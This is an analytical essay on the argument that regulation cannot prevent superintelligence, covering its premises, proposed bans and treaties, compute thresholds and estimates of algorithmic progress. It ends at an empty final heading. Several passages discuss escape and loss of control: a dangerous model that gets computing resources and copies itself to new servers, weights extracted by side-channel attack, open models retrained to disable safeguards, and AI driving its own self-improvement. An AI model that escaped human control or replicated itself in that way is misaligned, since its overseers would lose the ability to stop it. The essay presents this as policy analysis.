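# The argument that regulation cannot prevent superintelligence: its premises, its politics and the policies drawn from it

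## What the genie-bottle argument claims

The genie-bottle argument, also called the futility argument, holds that no law or treaty can stop people from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. The argument's name comes from a stock phrase. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, Kirill Dmitriev, a special representative of the Russian president and head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, replied on X, "You can't put the genie back in the bottle." The Russian news agency TASS reported the remark on 13 September in *Slowing AI development no longer appears possible*. Testimony to the US Senate has also used the image.

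The claim is only that regulation meant to prevent superintelligence would fail, whatever its merits. Someone can therefore accept it and still wish that prevention were possible. Dmitriev went further than the argument requires. He was answering a proposal to slow AI down, and the claim that nobody can slow it implies that nobody can stop it.

People who use the phrase seldom spell out the reasoning behind it. Pieced together from what they do say, it runs as follows:

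1. Nobody can recall knowledge and copies that are already in circulation.
2. The means of building AI grow cheaper, so any system of control has to cover ever more people.
3. Rivals overtake whoever stops.
4. Nobody can check or enforce an agreement under which everyone would stop together.

Therefore, regulation cannot prevent superintelligence.

Most speakers rely on one or two of these premises. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, used premise 3 when he said that rushed regulation would mean losing "the race to China", as quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, added premise 4 because he saw little chance that China or other adversaries would abide by an international ban. He also stated the conclusion directly: "AI will become more capable whether Washington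 is prepared for it or not."

The premises depend on one another. Premise 3 by itself shows only that a company or country loses by stopping alone, and the obvious response is to stop together. Premise 4 is meant to rule that out. Premise 2 matters mostly for the future, because an agreement that works while only a handful of companies can afford to try building superintelligence may not work once thousands can. Premise 1 covers only what already exists, which does not include superintelligence, so it needs the further claim that what is already in circulation is enough to build it.

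The argument also assumes that someone can build superintelligence. A critic who doubts this may call a ban pointless for a different reason, as in the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*: "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Some people in the industry expect superintelligence soon but still reject fatalism about it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he urged his colleagues in the same post to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

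### The technical terms

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. An automated process called training sets these numbers. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or consent, which is why copies matter so much to premise 1.

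Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The American industry argued over this practice in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models. Three days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, because both help Chinese developers produce powerful open-weight models. He did not ask for a blanket ban.

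Training and inference both use compute, or calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute, and premise 2 rests partly on this algorithmic progress.

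A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. Scher and colleagues counted the two models just named as near the frontier in 2025. The blogger Zvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model as of early December 2026.

Superintelligence is harder to define than any of these. Raus's first objection is that there is "no technical, scientific or legal definition" of the point at which a model reaches it. Thirteen days after his column appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal definition in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill covers any AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that is capable of planning the destruction or disempowerment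 of humanity. "Most tasks" is a much lower bar than "all tasks", and a court would still need some way of measuring either.

### What prevention would mean

Prevention means stopping anyone from building superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. It differs from regulating how people use the AI that already exists. Raus, for example, accepts regulation of use. He wants the government to enforce existing law when an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, and to amend the law where it has gaps.

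*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that efforts to prevent superintelligence had reached two legislatures by September 2026. The measures under discussion in those legislatures and elsewhere fall into a few kinds, and proposals often combine them.

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release an advanced model to the public. Regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

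A compute threshold is a legal limit, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a training run needs permission or is illegal. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Such limits partly avoid the problem of definition, because an inspector can count operations without knowing how capable the model will be. But they are crude, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues admit this, so they set the threshold for prohibition low, below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

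A moratorium halts development for a period or until some condition is met. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes a moratorium, which would pause the most powerful systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules. A treaty would create binding obligations between states. Sanders has asked Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate one that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues have published a full draft treaty. Pacing deliberately slows frontier development without stopping it, and the company heads were asking for this when Dmitriev answered them.

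The premises do not apply equally to all of these measures. Premise 3 applies directly to a national licence or moratorium, which binds developers in only one country. A treaty is an attempt to get round premise 3, and whether it can work depends on whether premise 4 is true. Premise 2 applies most to a fixed compute threshold, because algorithmic progress steadily increases what a developer can do below it.

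The best-known definition of prevention comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is also "strong public buy-in". The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatories soon after its release. The count on the statement's site later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

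The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how public support would be measured or what legal instrument would be used. Zvi, who thinks a statement of principle doesn't need these details, reads it as saying roughly that nobody may take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under present conditions. Raus assumes a far wider ban, one that "would stop the continued improvement of AI models altogether". Casar denies that his bill is meant to do this ("No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT"), although a freeze on the most advanced systems would stop them from improving for as long as it lasted. The draft treaty is closer to what Raus fears. It would leave existing applications in use but halt the advance of general capabilities well short of superintelligence, on the grounds that AI able to automate AI research could cover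 the remaining distance too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Four meanings of "futile"

Someone who calls prevention futile may mean that it is physically impossible, that it would require unacceptable sacrifices, that governments will never agree to it, or that it can only delay superintelligence. People often support one of these claims with evidence for another.

*Can Government Regulate Artificial Super Intelligence?*, published in 2023 on the libertarian site Mises Wire, bluntly concludes that governments seeking to control AI and its descendants "might as well try to capture a lightning bolt in a bottle". It argues that nobody can exercise caution with a technology that is smarter than they are and gets smarter every second. That may well be right about a machine that has already been built, but it doesn't show whether a government could have kept chips and money from the people building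 it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, holds much the same belief, that no human could control such systems, but argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that governments should therefore prohibit them worldwide. Even a measure that cannot prevent superintelligence may be politically possible. The bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Parliament could pass it, but the ban would have no force over a laboratory in California, which is presumably why the bill would also oblige the government to champion an international agreement.

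A separate objection is that regulation would be too expensive. *Becoming ungovernable* (2023), an American Enterprise Institute opinion article that ran in the Washington Examiner, asked whether AI regulation was feasible and answered partly that mitigating every anticipated risk "is prohibitively expensive". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme would forgo benefits from more capable AI, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. A reader may find these drawbacks unacceptable, but they are the drawbacks of an agreement that works, not evidence that it would fail. Whether they are acceptable depends on the danger the agreement averts. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, though someone who puts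 the chance near zero will not find the agreement justified.

Evidence about politics is the easiest to find. Scripps News reported that the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its sponsors unveiled it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they believe it would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect now. These judgements are consistent. A government's refusal is a choice, and people do change their minds on this subject. Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023. By September 2026 he was proposing one himself, because he thought the capabilities of the models had made the situation "totally different" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

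Regulation that cannot prevent superintelligence might still delay it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before the next competitor did. If these estimates are correct, the measures would not prevent superintelligence for good, but the time gained could still be valuable. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on making the systems safer. Miotti replies that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. They disagree about what anyone could accomplish in the extra time, which a forecast of a pause's length cannot settle. The *Statement on Superintelligence*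 asks for a prohibition that is formally temporary, so by its standard a delay succeeds if it lasts long enough for the two conditions to be met.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

All four meanings concern whether prevention is possible, and on what terms. Opponents of a ban often raise other objections too, which can be sorted using three categories from the economist Albert Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of the standard objections to reform. According to his definitions, as reproduced on the blog Waggish, the futility thesis holds that attempts at social transformation fail to "make a dent". The perversity thesis holds that a reform worsens the condition it was meant to remedy, and the jeopardy thesis that a reform is not worth making because it endangers "some previous, precious accomplishment".

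The New York Review of Books sums up Hirschman's view of such objections as "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". Some may still be right, however, and sorting an objection into one of his classes does not refute it. Hirschman himself wrote, in a passage quoted in the entry for *The Rhetoric of Reaction* on Kris Yotam's wiki, that people should assess the dangers of both action and inaction, and that neither can ever be known with certainty. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* argues that his three theses capture conservatism but miss what is distinctive about reaction. For AI, the scheme is most useful for telling claims apart, since each of the three needs its own kind of evidence.

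Raus's column contains all three arguments within a few paragraphs. Raus argues futility by saying that China would not comply, and jeopardy by saying that a domestic ban would constrain America and put its lead at risk. Raus also argues that the country would lose the improved models it needs for cyberdefence while companies like DeepSeek kept advancing. This is close to perversity, because AI-driven cyberattacks are among the dangers that have pushed lawmakers towards restrictions. The futility claim depends on whether anyone could still build superintelligence under a ban, the jeopardy claim on how large the American lead is and what losing it would mean, and the perversity claim on whether attackers would gain more than defenders.

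Futility and jeopardy are also hard to argue together. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", has warned that an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency modeled on the American drug regulator, could make the US lose the race to China. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." His warning makes sense only if regulation can slow the leading American companies by months, which Dmitriev said nobody could do. The two positions are compatible if a law restrains only the country that passes it. But anyone who takes that view has given up the claim that nobody can slow AI, and is relying on premises 3 and 4 about what rivals would do and whether anyone could hold them to an agreement.

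## What can no longer be recalled, and what has not yet been built

The genie image most directly expresses premise 1, that nobody can recall what is already in circulation. The premise is largely true of existing AI. Methods, weights and chips have all spread beyond their makers' control, though some would be easier to recover than others.

### What is already out

Methods are the hardest to take back, since governments can restrict future research but cannot make people forget techniques they have read about. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. He expects that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some limits on research. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish openly, including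 on ways to spread one training run across many separate sites. He sees one advantage for governments in how few people can currently advance the frontier, since a state would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed.

Open weights also cannot be recalled. A developer can take a model down from its own site, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, concludes that there is no way to recall every copy. Developers cannot reliably fix flaws in these copies, because people may never install the update, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers have no central way to see how people use or alter the model. Identifying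 marks embedded in a model or its output may help investigators trace a copy to its source, but they do not let the developer retrieve it, and they are harder to maintain in open-weight models.

Chips are different because nobody can copy them like a file. The vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Barnett therefore thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and lawful sales are quickly increasing the number of chips in smaller countries. Even if governments tracked a high percentage of chips, a ban could fail if the rest were enough for one large secret training run. Barnett thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Chips that a state has moved into hidden facilities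 would be easier to recover, given enough political will.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A model can be impossible to recall in practice even if its developer never releases it. Suppose a company trains a model, decides it is too dangerous and deletes it. Barnett argues that the company's government might be unable to convince other states that every copy was gone, even if that were true.

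Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also routinely produces many copies, as developers run numerous instances of the weights on different chips at once and regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at successive stages. A tamper-proof log of the training run would not fully solve the problem, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware (a side-channel attack). Extraction would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider, so an inspector could not simply trust the organisation that did the deleting.

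His minimum response to the creation of a dangerous model would be to monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for leaks of the weights. He concedes that even this might be too late if someone had copied the weights before monitoring began.

A supporter of the futility argument can fairly cite all of this. It shows that a government may be unable to undo the mistake of waiting for a dangerous model to appear. Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains one.

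### Superintelligence has no copies to recall

Today's AI can no longer be recalled, but prevention concerns systems that nobody has trained, so it doesn't require retrieving weights or verifying that they were deleted. Someone who downloads the best open-weight model can run it indefinitely and adapt it to new purposes, but somebody still has to build a much more capable successor. A ban on building that successor can therefore leave every existing copy in place, and the regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models.

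The distinction matters because training a model is much easier to restrict than running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few GPUs. Governments trying to prevent a training run can concentrate on large installations. To stop people from running a model already in circulation, they would have to find and monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

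This gap between training and inference depends on current methods and could narrow. Developers already improve some models' performance by letting them compute for longer before they answer, so capability depends partly on inference. If people could make an existing model dangerous in this way, controlling training would no longer be enough. Barnett notes, however, that this might take so much inference that only large clusters could supply it, and his regime would already monitor those.

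Premise 1 therefore supports the conclusion only if people can build superintelligence from what is already in circulation, without the large training runs that a government could still stop.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett asks whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. He lists 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

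| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new chip production | Developers or states subvert the monitoring of chips |
| Compute thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues; new paradigms emerge or inference scaling advances | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | |
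| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an autonomous one | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI and the public supports it; geopolitics shifts | AI companies gain influence; states refuse international verification; deterrence and enforcement are lacking |

On this assessment, five of the pathways are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. Two of the five concern methods, which fits the part of premise 1 that is hardest to dispute. The other three concern catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett does not think that existing systems fall into that class, even though he defines it broadly to include models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop one that could, and models that someone could modify to do either.

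Barnett also marks which pathways would lead to which others. Eight of the other fourteen pathways can directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which can lead to the model's release. His worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing resources and copy itself to new servers without human help. He cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

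The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He did not measure reversibility or estimate how likely each pathway is, and another analyst could reasonably rate several entries differently. He counts states' refusal of international verification as reversible, presumably because governments can change their minds, although he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), he and Scher call an internationally coordinated halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and want governments to build the capacity for it in advance. That view gives him reason to stress urgency and also to believe that it is not yet too late.

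Barnett does not claim to know when it will be too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments might therefore recognise the point of no return only after passing it, which Barnett takes as a reason to act early. Given the same uncertainty, a pessimist could suspect that the point has already passed but could not show that it has.

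### Could today's models build the next ones?

A defender of the futility argument can accept the distinction between existing and unbuilt systems but reply that it is breaking down. If people can modify a released model into a dangerous one, or use it to automate AI research, whether it can be recalled matters after all.

People do modify released models. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited analyses that found numerous open-weight models people had trained further to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. This is good evidence that people can remove a developer's restrictions after release. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can turn a released model into superintelligence, because removing a safeguard mostly exposes abilities the model already had.

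Automated research is the more serious possibility. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to findings quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

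The estimate relies partly on an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

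This result bears on a commitment by Anthropic, which plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi also quotes, thinks it now looks as if they have. On 17 November, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had deployed externally to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Zvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

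The doubling is an uncertain estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choice of analysis. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It also said the figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

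Outsiders cannot examine most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing among other problems.

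AI can speed up research as an assistant, but it is still some way from doing research alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from assistance, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A system that designed and developed its own successor without human help would be capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome was not inevitable. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he acknowledges that the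 estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

Premise 1 depends partly on where the models doing this work are held. The Indian Express reported that the gains at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, so a government could still act against the company that holds them. That may not remain true of models with similar abilities. The leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the closed ones in late 2025. If the gap has not widened, people could be downloading equivalents of Anthropic's October 2026 models by the autumn of 2027. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable models openly unless governments intervene.

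Someone who downloaded a model would still lack a frontier laboratory's other resources. Anthropic's researchers have large data centres for testing the ideas their models help to produce. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold the company back over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that forecast, which did not cover groups with only a few GPUs. Barnett fears that models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. If he is right, releasing such a model would give many people the means to work towards superintelligence on hardware that governments would struggle to monitor. If progress continues to depend on large experiments, those people would still need big clusters, which governments can find.

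## Falling costs and the number of people who would have to be controlled

Governments can find big clusters, but the cluster a developer needs for any given capability keeps getting smaller. The strength of premise 2 depends on how soon small groups can afford what only a few companies can afford now.

### How fast the requirement falls

Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculation per dollar and because better algorithms and data reduce the amount of calculation a developer needs. In an early example from Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Algorithmic progress is faster, but the main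 estimates of its speed differ by a factor of 20.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

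Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which they estimated from only 12 models. Depending on which Llama generation supplies it, the annual factor could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

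Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a dozen levels on an index of benchmark scores, he identified the models that set successive records between 2023 and 2025 for reaching that level with the least compute. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each line was about 60. Individual lines ranged from 2 to about 30,000. Scher's own estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

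In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that such a wide spread showed the method to be unreliable. The critic also pointed out that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. Yet Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, with a twentieth of its training compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, but warned that this measure would probably overstate true catch-up progress.

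Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the researchers counted different things. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can cheaply reproduce an existing capability. Followers can use the leader's model to generate training data or as a teacher for distillation, which can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate to isolate what a developer gets from its own compute. Scher included them because real followers will use whatever models exist. Unlike the 2024 estimate, his data also cover the recent years in which developers learned to train models to reason.

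The rest of the gap reflects poor data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so long data series are rare. The 2024 estimate also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any moment, which is false, and correcting for this could make the rate much slower or much faster. The Epoch AI post, whose author worked on that estimate, concludes that progress is probably several-fold a year and gives a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates between 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Amodei.

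Premise 2 is about how many people can reach a capability after the leaders have, so catch-up is the more relevant measure. This favours the higher estimates, although they are also the least certain.

### When sixteen chips would be enough

A simple formula shows how soon a model could come within reach of a small group. If training it takes C FLOP today, the group can afford c FLOP, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

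years = ln(C/c) / ln(g)

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by one estimate. A group running 16 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, for a year at 40% of their maximum speed could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute needed to train a model like Grok 4 would have to fall about 2,500-fold for the group to train one in that time.

| Annual fall in compute needed (g) | Where the rate comes from | Years until 16 chips suffice |
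|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.4 |
| 10× | Best guess in the post from Epoch AI | 3.4 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.8 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.9 |

Starting from GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 would cut 1.5 years from the slowest case and about five months from the fastest, because GPT-5, released about a month later, performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If better chips let a fixed budget buy 1.5 times as much compute each year, the slowest case falls from 7.1 years to 5.2. A Grok 4-class training run would drop below 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for prohibition, after 5.7 years if the compute it needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after 1.5 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

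At any of these rates, a fixed compute threshold would stop covering models like Grok 4 within a decade. That is a serious problem for such a threshold, but the calculation concerns a capability that already exists. Nobody knows what C would be for superintelligence. If it were 10,000 times Grok 4's, a number chosen for illustration, the threshold would stop covering it after 15.5 years at a rate of 3 and after 4.2 years at a rate of 60.

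The formula also treats g as a constant, but a ban would probably reduce it. Part of catch-up progress comes from copying a stronger model, and under a ban on building superintelligence nobody would have a superintelligent model to copy. Distillation can bring an existing capability to more people, but it cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the one being copied. Barnett's regime would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would slow progress directly if governments could enforce it.

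A limit on compute might slow algorithmic progress even without restrictions on research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which earlier work had put at 22,000-fold. When they removed innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and it kept growing. They extrapolated that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, explain most of the gains they could reconstruct.

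If that is right, much of the apparently steady flow of new ideas came from running a few old ideas on ever more compute, and a cap on compute would cut much of it off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³. Epoch AI's post notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a cap would not stop people from improving data. Researchers confined to small runs would also put more effort into making them work. A ban would probably lower g, but there is no good estimate of how much.

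### Hanson's ever-widening regulator

The economist Robin Hanson made the fullest case for premise 2 in 2026. He starts from the assumption behind most pause proposals, that only a few identifiable companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can build AI powerful enough to worry about. A treaty between two governments would then be enough.

Hanson argues that this won't last. The cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the last four years, within a range of 3 to 30. The number of countries, companies and organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is therefore rising fast. A regulator that wants to control AI of a given power as tightly as before has to cover all of them, and there is no obvious limit to how many there will be. Its rules might at first cover specialised chips and data centres, and later have to include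 ordinary hardware.

Software creates a similar problem. Today's most advanced systems share a recognisable structure that a law could single out, but many other structures might work as well. Hanson sees no natural line between AI and other programs that help people do things. Since regulatory agencies tend to expand even when technology and public opinion don't change, he thinks an AI agency could end up responsible for most software and hardware. The agency would also have to bind many countries, which he thinks would in effect require a world government. So far, global regulators have mostly had the power to scold or nudge, and seldom to compel.

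He considers the alternative of regulating only the most powerful systems of the day and relaxing the rules for weaker ones as they spread. This could work if stronger AIs kept weaker ones in check. But if the regulation holds the most powerful systems at a certain level, more and more people will reach that level, and the regulator will have to cover them too.

Hanson stops short of calling regulation futile. He allows that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so for him the question is how likely AIs are to escape human control and how bad that would be. His argument is mostly about the burden of control and how widely it would have to apply.

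The tenfold figure also measures the cost of running models, whereas prevention mainly concerns training them. Estimates of the fall in running costs vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites one estimate that the cost of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and another, from OpenAI, of 40. Some of the decline comes from price competition and better chips rather than better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, for open-weight models, algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year and hardware for about 1.3.

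That algorithmic component is close to the lower estimates for training, so Hanson's argument would still hold if it used training costs, though on a slower timetable. But that would change who needs to be watched. Unless the model can automate AI research, renting it for a tenth of last year's price does not enable a company to build a successor, and the supplier can still refuse or monitor the company's work.

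### What a regulator could do about it

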